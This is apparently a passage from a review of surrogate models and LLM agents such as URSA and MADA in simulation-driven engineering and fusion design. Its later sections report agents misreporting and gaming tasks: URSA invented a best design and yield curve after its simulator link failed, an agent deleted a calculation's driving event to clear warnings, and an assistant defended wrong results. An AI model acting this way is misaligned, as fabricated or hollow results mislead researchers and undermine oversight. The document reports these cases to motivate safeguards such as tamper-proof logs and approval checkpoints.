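Surrogates are unreliable outside the range of their training data. When Jekel and colleagues moved the inputs just 10 percent beyond that range, boundaries blurred and pockets of material vanished from the predicted images. Errors like these are visible in an image, but they are hard to spot when a surrogate returns a single number. Fan and colleagues tried their drag model on a sedan unlike the one in its training data. Its R² fell to −18.42, far worse than guessing the average, and its average error rose from 1.16 to 14.88 percent, which is larger than the drag reductions of about 4 to 10 percent they were looking for.

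Optimization makes the problem worse. Write the true score of a design as

J(x) = Ĵ(x) + e(x)

where Ĵ(x) is the surrogate's prediction and e(x) is its error. If a low score is good, the optimizer looks for a low Ĵ. It can find one because the design is good, or because the surrogate has badly underestimated the true score. Suppose 10,000 blades all make exactly 60 decibels of noise, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 decibel. The blade with the lowest prediction will typically appear to make about 56 decibels, although it is no quieter than the rest. The surrogate's average error is less than 1 decibel, but its error on the chosen blade is almost 4.

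Unlike these random errors, real errors tend to be largest where data are sparse, and they can lead an optimizer into those regions. *Deep Generative Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (2025) makes the same argument mathematically, showing that the design with the best predicted score need not have a good true score unless the surrogate's error is close to zero for that design. *HFORD* (2026), on microchip component design, calls the result an "optimization illusion". The surrogate does well on held-out data and the search appears to reach its target, but a full simulation shows that the chosen design misses it.

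Fusion researchers face the same risk. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) trains a neural network to propose laser pulses and uses a surrogate to score them. For any given pulse, the predicted and true distances from the target differ by at most the size of the surrogate's error. This limit is reassuring for ordinary pulses, but it offers little protection if the network learns to propose pulses for which the surrogate's error is large.

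### Keeping the search honest

Developers can restrict the search to designs for which they have reason to trust the surrogate. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) lists several ways to judge this. Developers can train several surrogates and measure how much they disagree, or check how much training data lies nearby. They can also use *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of the error range from the model's errors on held-out runs. The paper checks the surrogate's reliability only under the conditions that a design's own manoeuvres would reach, because requiring accuracy everywhere would rule out good designs over conditions they never meet.

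The fusion pulse study adds terms to the training score that penalize implausible pulses. One term keeps proposals close to known examples, and without it the network failed to learn physically workable pulses. However, a search that stays near familiar designs may miss a better one further away.

New simulations can extend the area where the surrogate is reliable. Fan and colleagues use the network's internal description of each car, a list of numbers h, and measure how unusual it is with the *Mahalanobis distance*:

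D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average description of the training cars and Σ describes how their features vary together. A car with an unusual combination of ordinary features can therefore be far from the average. If the best predicted car is more unusual than 60 percent of the training cars, the system runs the full simulator on it. It accepts the design if the surrogate's prediction was within 2.5 percent of the simulator's result and the drag has fallen. Otherwise it simulates more cars near that design, retrains the surrogate and starts the search again.

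For the unfamiliar sedan, the team simulated 150 variants and used 120 for retraining. Across the cars tested, full simulation confirmed drag reductions of about 4 to 10 percent. The optimizer was therefore not merely exploiting errors in the surrogate, but the simulator could still have errors that only a physical test would reveal.

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues built their method around retraining the surrogate. They began with a million random detector designs, fewer than 5 percent of which met the physical limits on light power. In each of five rounds, they optimized designs with the surrogate, ran about a million of the results through the real simulator and added them to the training data. Retraining on these designs corrected the surrogate where it had wrongly predicted good performance.

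Their first surrogate already found workable designs much better than any it had trained on, and simulator runs confirmed the improvement. Only the designs' performance fell outside the range of the training data. Their inputs stayed within the permitted range of every variable, so the result need not contradict the evidence on extrapolation.

Menon and colleagues recommend a simpler routine for MADA, in which the surrogate finds promising regions and full simulations check the best candidates. In their study, full simulations confirmed the region the surrogate had identified.

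### A prediction checked against experiment

The best-known physical test of this approach took place on 5 December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility, the fusion laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL). LLNL says its team trained neural networks on hundreds of thousands of simulations and on results from past experiments, using *transfer learning*, which adapts what a model has learned on one problem to a related problem with less data. The team also studied repeated shots of a single design to estimate how much small flaws, such as an uneven implosion, change the result from shot to shot. It then applied that estimate to a new design that human experts had developed.

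A few days before the shot, the team used the model to estimate a 50.2 percent chance that fusion would release more energy than the laser delivered. The estimate for the design behind the previous record was 17.3 percent. The team also projected a yield two to three times the record of 1.35 megajoules. In the shot, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules, 2.3 times the old record.

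*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher probability of ignition, above 70 percent. One successful shot can't settle which figure was better, and a failure would have been almost as consistent with a forecast of 50.2 percent. The measured yield is stronger evidence because it could easily have fallen outside the projected range. Kelli Humbird, a physicist on the team, cautioned that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model" and said the team hoped to repeat the test on the next several experiments.

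## Choosing the next design to test

After each round of results, a research loop must choose the next design to test. Suppose the fan study has found a fairly quiet blade with serrations 4 millimetres deep. The loop could try 3.9 and 4.1 millimetres, which will probably change little. Or it could try a heavily swept blade unlike any it has tested, which will probably be worse but might be much quieter. Specialists call refining a good design *exploitation* and testing an uncertain one *exploration*. Without exploration, a loop may settle on the best blade of one kind and never find a better kind, but it wastes most of its runs if it only explores.

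### Expected improvement

*Bayesian optimization* uses a formula to choose the next design to test. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a cycle in which software fits a surrogate model, often a Gaussian process, to the designs tested so far. The software then chooses the next design, runs the real test on it and updates the surrogate with the result. For each untested design, the surrogate gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ. An *acquisition function* combines these into a single score, and the loop tests the design with the best score.

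A common acquisition function is *expected improvement*. When lower is better, a test improves on the best result so far by (best − f) if the new result f is lower, and by zero if it isn't. Averaging this improvement over the surrogate's bell curve of possible results gives

expected improvement = (best − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (best − μ)/σ

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve (mean zero, standard deviation one) falls below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. The first term favors designs predicted to perform well, and the second favors designs whose performance is uncertain.

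Suppose the best blade so far scores 10.0, and the loop is considering two others:

| | Blade A | Blade B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score, μ | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| z | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| (best − μ)Φ(z) | 0.195 | −0.084 |
| σφ(z) | 0.005 | 0.391 |
| Expected improvement | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The loop tests blade B, although the surrogate predicts that it will score worse than the current best. Blade A has a 98 percent chance of beating the best score, and blade B has only a 42 percent chance. But A would probably gain about 0.2, while B has about a one-in-nine chance of gaining a full point or more. If B fails to beat the best score, the loop has lost one run and still has its old best blade, so the formula counts any such result as zero gain.

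The choice depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5 for blade B, B's expected improvement would fall to 0.12 and the loop would test A. The loop can therefore skip designs it should test if the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are too low.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses several other rules as baselines. One scores each design by its prediction plus two standard deviations, or minus two when lower is better. This rule also picks blade B, with a score of 8.2 against 9.6. *Thompson sampling* draws one random version of the whole landscape that fits the data and tests the best design in it. A greedy rule ignores σ and picks A.

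Bayesian optimization works best with a small number of variables. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that versions built for many variables usually assume hundreds or thousands of tests are available. One of them needed 20 to 30 tests just to find the two variables that mattered among 100. The method also treats variables as bare numbers, so relabelling "serration depth" as "variable 3" would not change the search.

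### Language models as optimizers

A language model can also choose the next design without a formula. The prompt gives the goal, the variables with their permitted ranges, and past designs with their scores, and the model writes a design to test. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) gives the example of OPRO, which improves prompts by showing the model its past solutions.

The model was probably trained on thousands of pages about fans, so its first blade may already be reasonable, whereas Bayesian optimization usually starts from a random or evenly spread sample. The model can also use more than the score. If a simulation shows that most of the noise comes from the blade tip, the model can change the tip.

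How a language model balances refining and exploring is harder to know. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) compares the model to a "soft acquisition function" because a single pass through the network weighs the earlier results and produces the next design. But researchers can't inspect that weighing as they can inspect μ and σ. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that exploration can mean testing where uncertainty is high or covering different parts of the design space. A language model may mix the two, whereas Bayesian optimization makes the choice explicit.

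Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, measured how much the model's background knowledge helps. On six practical tasks, such as tuning a database, they first hid the names of the task and its variables from an agent. Restoring the names raised the agent's average score from 0.465 to 0.595 (higher is better). Adding detailed expert advice, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others, lowered the average slightly to 0.569.

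Another test used artificial problems with 12 variables, only four of which affected the outcome. Correct advice about which four mattered and how the outcome varied with them raised the score from 0.685 to 0.872. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when the advice identified the wrong variables.

Unlike a model that only answers a prompt, an agent can work on the problem before each resource-intensive test. It can write code to analyse earlier results, fit its own surrogate model, or ask a Bayesian optimizer for a suggestion, which it is free to ignore. In one of Chen and colleagues' chip-design tasks, the agent fitted a simple linear model to the layouts it had tried and used the pattern it found to design a better one. Giving agents ready-made Bayesian tools did not improve their average score.

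### Evolving a population of programs

Evolutionary search keeps many designs at once. It makes variants of the better ones by changing them slightly at random or combining parts of two designs, then tests the variants and discards the weakest. The population improves over many generations. The method doesn't need a surrogate or any knowledge of fans, but it usually needs many tests.

Google's AlphaEvolve replaces most of the randomness with a language model. Its designs are computer programs. The model rewrites promising ones, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. Menon and colleagues credit it with better methods for multiplying matrices and improved scheduling in Google's data centres. For the fan, such a system might evolve the code that draws the blade, and could produce shapes that no fixed list of variables allows.

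URSA's fusion search, by contrast, followed one line of reasoning from each design to the next. If the agent misreads a result in such a search, the whole search may go the wrong way. A search that keeps a population of designs is less vulnerable to a single mistake because it has other lines to continue from. But it needs many evaluations, so it suits a program that runs in seconds much better than a simulation that takes a day.

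A language model can also set up an evolutionary search and then let it run without intervening. In *Agentic Optimization*, Mashak and Schrum (2026) had five models read a description of each design problem, then choose and configure a conventional evolutionary algorithm. Three of the five did better overall than every standard baseline. In some cases the model had chosen the same algorithm as the baseline it beat, so the gain came from better settings.

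### URSA's fusion-capsule test

Grosskopf and colleagues compared URSA with Bayesian optimization on designing a simulated fusion capsule to raise its neutron yield. URSA's agents debated a first design and ran it. The researchers then told the execution agent ten times to run a design with a higher yield. Bayesian optimization began with either 10 or 50 designs spread across the design space. The table shows how many simulator runs each method needed to reach similar performance.

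| Method | Searches | Simulator runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| URSA | 3 | Under 10 |
| Bayesian optimization, 10 starting designs | 4 | 47 in the best search |
| Bayesian optimization, 50 starting designs | 1 | About 65 |

The last figure is approximate because the paper gives a total of 65, but its 50 starting designs and 18 further runs add up to 68.

Eight searches are very few for this comparison. The researchers never ran the same version of URSA twice. The second and third URSA searches used newer models than the first, and the third also had an extra sentence encouraging creativity. Bayesian optimization with the large start ran only once. However, the figure of 47 comes from the best of four searches, so the researchers did not compare URSA with an unlucky one. A gap of this size probably isn't chance, but three searches are too few to tell how often URSA would fail.

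URSA also began with more information than Bayesian optimization. Its prompt included the published design paper, while Bayesian optimization had to learn everything from its own runs. The paper explained which physics mattered, although it did not contain the answer because it covered a different type of fusion experiment. A more even comparison would have let an expert use the same paper to narrow the ranges or choose the starting designs for Bayesian optimization.

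URSA's prompt contained another hint, a yield that it should be able to exceed. An agent with that number can recognize a mediocre result and knows that a better design exists. The expected improvement formula has no input for such a number, and in a new problem nobody would know it. All three searches seem to have had both the paper and the target, so the test can't separate the effects of these hints from the agent's own skill.

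The simulator was one-dimensional, so it tracked only distance from the centre and treated the capsule as perfectly round. Real implosions can fail because small bumps grow into large ones, which a one-dimensional code cannot represent, so the winning designs might perform badly in a fuller simulation. Both methods used the same code, so the simplification doesn't explain why URSA needed fewer runs.

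Gains found in a simplified model often shrink in a more detailed one. Starostina and colleagues had an agent redesign a stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. In the simplified model used for the search, one of its designs lowered the quantity being minimized by about 25 percent. In a more detailed model that the agent had not used, the same design was 14 percent less strained than the original.

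An evaluation count is also meaningful only if the evaluations took place. While Grosskopf and colleagues were developing the test, URSA's connection to the simulator failed. In one instance, the agent noted the failure but still reported a successful optimization, with an invented best design and a plausible curve of rising yields. The researchers recommend keeping logs that do not depend on the language model.

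### MADA's search in both directions

Menon and colleagues gave MADA a problem with four variables that describe the shape of a metal surface. When a shock wave reaches the surface, small bumps can grow into jets. The agents used a surrogate model in place of the simulator, first to minimize this growth and then to maximize it. Only the direction of the objective changed between the two tasks, which also matters for misuse.

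The team ran MADA five times in each direction and compared it with 100 runs of a gradient-based optimizer from earlier work by Jekel and colleagues. This kind of optimizer starts at a random point and follows the slope until it can't improve further. It is fast, but it stops at the nearest low point even if there is a much lower one elsewhere.

When minimizing, MADA found the best known value in all five runs, each time in fewer than 40 evaluations. Many gradient runs got stuck at worse values, although the best of them matched MADA. When maximizing, all the MADA runs tended towards the same good value, but none found the best one. Many gradient runs also reached that good value.

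The minimizing result is weaker evidence than it appears. A surface with no bumps gives the shock wave nothing to amplify, so a model can infer the answer directly from the question. The gradient optimizer can't do this. The maximizing result is more informative because the obvious answer was wrong. The agents found a simple pattern that Menon and colleagues themselves describe as giving the most growth. One agent tried small changes to it, saw no improvement and concluded that it had reached a plateau, but some of the gradient runs had found a better one.

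The agents explored in the first of their three rounds and spent the other two refining the design that looked best, which is the failure that expected improvement is meant to prevent. The surrogate is so fast that they could have run thousands more tests. At that speed, saving evaluations has little value, and running a gradient optimizer from 100 random points is an excellent strategy. Menon and colleagues conclude that agents could benefit from complementary optimization methods.

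MADA explored more successfully in its 1,800-run campaign, which aimed to reduce the mixing of two fluids. After an initial sweep of 200 runs, the two best designs differed in a pair of whole-number settings. The agents proposed two large studies to refine the designs and two small ones that swapped those settings between them. The smallest study, with 60 runs, produced the best result of the campaign, about 11 percent better than the best from the 1,420 refinement runs.

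Menon and colleagues credit the agents' reasoning for the design. The swap was a sensible experiment, but evolutionary algorithms routinely make similar swaps when they combine two good designs. The team did not run a conventional optimizer on the same problem, so it is unclear whether one would have found the same design.

### How the claims compare with later tests

Several studies support the claim that agents can save simulator runs. In *LLM-Assisted Optimization for Simulation-Based Redesign*, Song, Michalek and McComb (2026) asked language models to adapt an electric-car battery pack to changes such as a higher metal price or a smaller space. Searches that used the models were as good as conventional optimizers at finding workable designs and needed 80 percent fewer simulator runs. Three times as many of them ended near the best design as conventional searches did. Some of the conventional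 searches started from the old battery design and still did worse, which answers one objection to URSA's test. Starostina and colleagues cite a larger saving, in which an agent came within 1 percent of the best building energy system in about 20 simulations, compared with about 190 for the best conventional method.

Other results are less favourable. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM agents with conventional methods at tuning 14 settings for training a small language model, with 24 hours of training time for each search. The best conventional methods beat every agent that could change only those settings. Some agents did worse than random search, partly because they kept choosing settings that exhausted the computer's memory, even though the prompt listed their earlier failures. An agent that could rewrite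 the training code came close to the best conventional method but did not beat it.

*SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark on tuning physics simulations, found a small difference between language models and Bayesian optimization. At its highest accuracy level, five language models succeeded 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 63 percent for Bayesian optimization. At the lowest level, the figures were 76 and 74 percent.

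Akke and colleagues tested five models on seven datasets from chemistry, biology and materials research. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but not on average across all seven. Their reasoning mentioned exploration in 92 percent of cases, yet they kept choosing candidates close to those already in the prompt and avoided the uncertain ones. Explicitly telling them to explore made no difference. When the researchers removed past results from the prompt and let the models learn from them only through a statistical tool, the models explored much more, but their scores did not clearly improve. These findings match MADA's failure when maximizing.

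Chen and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in October. Their agents beat the best conventional optimizer in four of five fields and lost in database tuning. The agents could write and run their own analysis code, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of Akke and colleagues. The scoring also favors methods that find good designs early, even if others catch up, because seventy percent of each score comes from the quality of the best design found so far, averaged over the whole search.

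### When an agent has the advantage

The number of variables explains some of the disagreement. Starostina and colleagues tested agents on three problems with budgets of 13 to 15 simulations each. The smallest problem, a single bend of the stent, had four variables. Bayesian optimization reduced the strain by 8.6 to 15.4 percent in five searches. Four language models reduced it by 19 to 22 percent in their best sessions, but only one of the six models tested beat the typical Bayesian result in at least two of its three sessions.

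The full stent had about 1,650 adjustable values, far too many for Bayesian optimization with so few runs. GPT-6 Astra lowered the strain objective by 32 percent with 14 new designs, and the language model cost $19. An industrial shape optimizer lowered it by 10 percent from the same starting design. The agent mostly gave whole groups of bends the same shape, which reduced the problem to between 27 and 40 values. A person would normally have to make that simplification before a conventional optimizer could start. The team ran the agent on the full stent only twice, and the first of those runs had helped to develop the method.

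Agents might also do well simply because they remember good designs from their training. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested this by giving agents shuffled results, so that each candidate appeared with another's score. The agents did just as well as they did with the true results. If that held generally, a loop built around a language model would gain nothing from its simulations.

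Starostina and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer model and got a different result. After the first round of the stent study, they shuffled the strain results among similar bends and asked the agent which bends would be most strained in its next designs. Of its 18 predictions, 14 named a bend that was among the five most strained in the shuffled results, and only one named a bend that was among the five most strained in the real results. When the agent was given the real results, 12 of 18 predictions were right. The agent was clearly using the data, but its first idea had come from prior knowledge, and three-quarters of the total gain came in the first round, before it had seen results for any of its own designs.

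Akke and colleagues suggest another explanation for the earlier finding. Shuffling the scores leaves the same candidates in the prompt, so a model that stays close to the candidates it has seen may behave similarly with or without shuffling. Their own models reacted too strongly to new results rather than ignoring them.

### Combining the methods

Language models tend to help most at the start of a search, so many researchers now combine them with conventional optimizers. LLAMBO, an early example, uses a language model to suggest starting points and candidates for Bayesian optimization. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators* (2026), which studied a simulator for chip manufacturing, found that a language model's proposals sped up the early search, while screening with a surrogate model became useful once at least 36 results had accumulated. Combining the two gave the lowest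 final error.

Ferreira and colleagues combined a language model more closely with an evolutionary optimizer. In their system, Centaur, the optimizer proposes every test, but in 30 percent of them the language model sees the optimizer's internal estimates and may replace its suggestion. With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur had the best average result in the study. The paper also reports that Centaur beat every conventional method even with a very small language model, but that margin was much smaller than the variation among the three repeats, so it may be due to chance.

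The simplest combination is to let the agent start the search and a conventional optimizer finish it. Chen and colleagues tried this and scored 0.570, practically the same as the 0.569 from an agent that ran the whole search. The conventional optimizer alone scored 0.475. In a fusion study like URSA's, the agent could choose the first few capsules and Bayesian optimization could choose the rest, which would also reduce the risk that the agent settles too early on a plausible design.

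## Running the simulations and checking the results

Once a loop has chosen its next designs, it must turn them into files that the simulator accepts, queue the runs on a supercomputer, identify the failed ones and interpret the rest. Engineers usually write new scripts for this work in each study, but MADA uses language-model agents to do it.

### One request from start to finish

In the first study by Menon and colleagues, the user described a shock wave crossing a wavy boundary between two materials. The user gave ranges for four variables that set the starting pattern of energy and asked for designs that kept jets at the boundary small while the boundary still moved fast.

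A planning component divides such a request into tasks. Before each turn, MADA summarizes the conversation so far and chooses which agent acts next. That agent does its work and sends the others a summary.

The geometry agent prepares the *mesh*, the grid of small cells in which the simulator solves its equations. A search of the manuals first adds the relevant functions to the agent's prompt, and the agent then writes commands for one of two meshing programs. Models that read images often miss details in drawings, so for one of the programs the agent gets the shape as a text list of every corner, edge and surface, with the position and neighbours of each.

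The design agent then picks 20 designs by Latin hypercube sampling. The job agent calls one tool to write the input files and another to submit the runs. As results arrive, the design agent scores and ranks them, then proposes 20 more designs close to the best one. After each round, the user sees a ranked table with pictures and can ask for another round or stop.

Splitting the work keeps each agent's prompt short, which matters because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. But every handoff takes time, and one agent may misinterpret another's output.

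### The interface between agents and programs

The agents reach all these programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each tool has a small program called a server, which publishes a list of functions with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent reads the list and sends a request in a fixed format. The server checks the inputs, runs the tool and returns either the result or a specific error message. If a fan company's server accepts serrations of up to 5 millimetres and the agent requests 50, the server returns an error and the agent can correct the number before the run uses any computing time.

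The main work in connecting MADA to the laboratory's software was writing the servers. These can be reused, and the same server for the job scheduler handled studies with two different simulators.

Whoever writes the server also decides what the agent can do. Menon and colleagues found that agents made fewer mistakes with narrow functions, such as submitting a list of jobs, than with broad access to a program. Shachar and colleagues also gave their agents a fixed set of tools instead of letting them run any code they wrote. URSA's execution agent writes and runs its own code, which lets it take on jobs that nobody prepared for but also let it overwrite its own data file.

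MCP works by request and reply, which Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider a poor fit for jobs that run for hours or days. According to *FermiLink* (2026), a general coding agent may submit a job and then stop, or check the queue far too often. The FermiLink software watches the queue itself and calls the agent back when a job finishes or fails. MADA's scheduler tool returns job numbers immediately, and the agent uses them to check on the jobs later.

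This arrangement can handle very large campaigns. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (2026), Pham, Tummalapalli and colleagues used it at Argonne National Laboratory to screen porous materials that might collect water from air. A planning agent divided the work among other agents, and a conventional workflow program ran the thousands of simulations they requested. The agents added only 60 to 90 seconds to a campaign, while a single simulation could take more than an hour. Four of 25 campaigns failed because the model gave a tool invalid inputs, and the team restarted them from the original request. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

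### The 40-run and 1,800-run studies

MADA finished the 40 simulations in its first study in about 40 minutes. Each simulation took about 20 minutes, and the supercomputer ran 20 at a time. Running them one after another would have taken more than 13 hours. The score fell from 4.1 for the starting design to 3.7 for the best one, a 10 percent improvement.

The 10 percent figure refers to a score that combines the size of the jets with the speed of the boundary, so the jets did not necessarily shrink by 10 percent. It also comes from a comparison with a single starting design, which a random sample of 20 designs might have beaten anyway. The saving in labour is more impressive. Menon and colleagues say that an expert typically needs days for a comparable study, although they did not time one.

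The later campaign was on the mixing of two fluids and had ten variables, eight continuous and two limited to whole numbers. In the table, A and B are the two best designs from the initial sweep. The last two rows are the cross-checks, which swapped the whole-number settings of A and B.

| Study | Runs | Best mixing score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial sweep | 200 | 0.0244 |
| Refining A | 1,000 | 0.0202 |
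| Refining B | 420 | 0.0204 |
| A with B's whole numbers | 120 | 0.0329 |
| B with A's whole numbers | 60 | 0.0179 |

The winning design came from the 60-run cross-check and scored 27 percent lower than any design in the initial sweep. Yet the agents gave the cross-check the fewest runs of any study and used almost four-fifths of the budget on refinement. They might have found an even better design if they had started with 60 runs of each study and then decided how to use the rest of the budget.

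In the 2025 study by Shachar and colleagues, agents used a surrogate model to revise a fusion capsule's design over nine rounds, until the model predicted that the capsule would ignite. The researchers note that a traditional optimizer would have succeeded too.

### How errors build up

A campaign like this has many steps at which an agent can make a mistake. If errors are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is

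P = (1 − ε(1 − c))ⁿ

where ε is the chance of an error at each step and c is the share of errors that a checker catches and corrects. With ε at 1 percent, each step is 99 percent reliable, and the results are:

| | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Checker that catches 80% of errors | 98% | 82% | 14% |

The checker cuts the error rate to a fifth, so the loop can take about five times as many steps with the same chance of success. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this much further by breaking a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors as they arose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the method as local error detection combined with voting. If three independent attempts at a step are each right 99 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000,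 so a 100-step task succeeds about 97 percent of the time. But voting does little when every attempt shares the same misunderstanding.

Real errors are often not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independence as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. Long tasks tend to either succeed or fail completely, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the failures.

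Some errors also matter far more than others. If the agent misunderstands the objective, all 1,800 simulations in a campaign will test the wrong thing, whereas a crash in one of them loses only one data point.

### Simulations that run but are wrong

Crashes are easy to notice because the simulator reports them, but other errors are much harder to see. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example involving simulations of moving atoms, which advance in tiny time steps. Suppose the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent uses 1 instead, the results are still sound, and if it uses 10, the simulation crashes. If it uses 3, the simulation finishes and produces plausible results, but the thermodynamics are corrupted. The same prompt can lead to a correct run one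 day and an unreported error the next.

Such errors are common. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, gave three language models 220 simulation tasks, with the simulator's error messages as their only feedback. Depending on the model, 74 to 83 percent of the simulations ran, but 39 to 40 percent of all 220 ran with equations or conditions that differed substantially from the request. The researchers then added a program that works out which equations an input file contains and lists any differences from the intended ones. This reduced the mismatches to between 28 and 31 percent. The language model itself drew up the list of intended equations from the user's request, so if it misread the request, the program checked against the wrong list.

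Conventional code can do some of the setup more reliably than a model. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to set up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. Without help, it produced 5 correctly structured input files in 20 attempts. With documentation and worked examples, all 20 files had the right structure, but none of the simulations passed every check. All 20 passed once conventional code calculated the starting pressures and well settings and repaired inconsistencies in the files. But someone has to write such code for each type of problem, and this test covered only two.

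The same team found that a simulation can pass a physics check without matching the user's request. One check compared the amount of carbon dioxide stored with the amount injected. The two matched even in simulations that injected it at 2.5 or 5 times the requested rate and continued past the requested stopping time. The team therefore added separate checks of the rate and timing against the user's request.

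### Bugs that look like discoveries

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher new to the field used AI assistants to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, from gas in a furnace. One version of the simulation used an equation that left out changes in the gas's density. This error made the gas run down by about 73 percent, much as it would if the growing sheet were using it up. Switching off the growth reaction is a simple control that exposes the mistake, because the gas should then not run down at all.

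The assistants gave little help in finding such errors. One defended wrong results through three revisions of the model, using physical reasoning that sounded expert. In another case, the gas entered the furnace at about four times the correct speed, and nobody noticed for 13 more prompts. Chiang and He recommend building a simulation in stages, each with a numerical test that the developer sets beforehand.

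Simulator bugs are more dangerous in an automated search, because the search can exploit them just as it exploits errors in a surrogate. Rerunning the winning design on a finer mesh or in a different simulator can reveal such bugs. Developers can also test the simulator on a problem with a known exact answer. Taverniers and colleagues tested one part of their simulator this way and found errors of at most about 1 percent.

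### Meeting the objective in the wrong way

An agent can also satisfy a request without doing what the user wanted. During development of the carbon dioxide system, the agent rewrote an input file to clear some warnings and also deleted the event that drove the calculation. The warnings disappeared, but the simulator exited without computing any time steps. When repairing an existing file, the system now makes only small local edits and checks that the parts that worked before are still there. In tests with three deliberately broken files, one such edit fixed each file.

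MADA's mixing study may have been open to a similar shortcut. Its ten variables appear to include the strength of gravity, so a search could reduce mixing by weakening the gravity that causes it. That answer would be useful only if the user could change this force in a real device. Fixing the variables the user cannot control before the search begins would prevent this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a broader safeguard, a "task contract" that records the goal, the limits and the required evidence at the start, so that the standard for success stays the same when the agent changes its plan.

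### Records that the agent cannot change

Agents sometimes report results that no simulation produced, as URSA did when it lost its connection to the simulator and invented a best design. Checking whether the numbers are physically plausible may not catch this, because language models are good at inventing plausible ones.

A better protection is a record that the agent can read but not write. The scheduler can supply part of it, since it numbers every job and tracks whether the job finished or failed. Ordinary code can take the score directly from the simulator's output and store it with the input file. If an agent reports 60 completed runs and the scheduler lists 56, a person can see the discrepancy without trusting the agent's account.

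Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend keeping the plan, tool calls, data and model versions, human approvals and test results for every run. They also call for signed records, which carry a cryptographic code that no longer matches if someone alters the contents. For actions with serious consequences, they want a further check against measurements the agent does not control.

Such a record can prove that a simulation ran, but not that it used the right physics. It may also be incomplete. The log kept by Taverniers and colleagues lists every default value their code supplied and the reason for it, but omits the values the language model chose.

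### Approval checkpoints

Menon and colleagues added approval checkpoints because full autonomy had wasted computing time, but they give no figures for the waste. They also did not run the same campaign with and without checkpoints, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Checkpoints make sense for large batches, as a rough calculation shows. The biggest study in the 1,800-run campaign had 1,000 runs of 10 to 15 minutes each, or about 170 to 250 hours of simulation. If one proposal in ten is badly conceived and an expert catches half of those, reviewing a batch of that size would save 8 to 12 hours of simulation on average and take perhaps a few minutes of the expert's time. Reviewing a single run would save less than a minute. MADA's checkpoints accordingly came before each new study rather than each run.

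Automatic checks can remove many bad runs before a person has to look. *LARA-HPC* (2026) uses the simulator's own dry-run mode, which tests a setup without running the full calculation. In *ChatAtom* (2026), the agent fills in a fixed template for each supercomputer job and submits only simulations that already have approval. The carbon dioxide system stops and requests human intervention when it recognizes a request that its simulator can't handle. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose as a general rule that an agent's autonomy should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and increase only as evidence of the agent's reliability accumulates.

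### Whether stronger models need less supervision

The 40-run study used OpenAI's o3 and the 1,800-run campaign used GPT-5.4, and newer models are considerably better at some of this work. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two Google models could tell valid short physics programs from ones with deliberate errors. The older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. Even with extended reasoning, it found none of the real defects in 31 percent of the faulty programs it correctly rejected. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 93 percent of the programs correctly just by reading them, and it identified at least one faulty line in every program it correctly rejected. These were textbook problems, much simpler than a laboratory's production code.

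The best models still fail at harder work most of the time. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 56 research projects that physicists had drawn from their own work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4 percent of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress is fast, but the remaining errors are hard for a loop to catch by checking itself. In about half of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts, reviewers found reasoning that was not rigorous enough. One typical fault was circular checking, in which the agent's test relied on the same wrong assumption as its answer. A checker that shares the agent's wrong assumptions can't catch 80 percent of the errors, however capable the model is.

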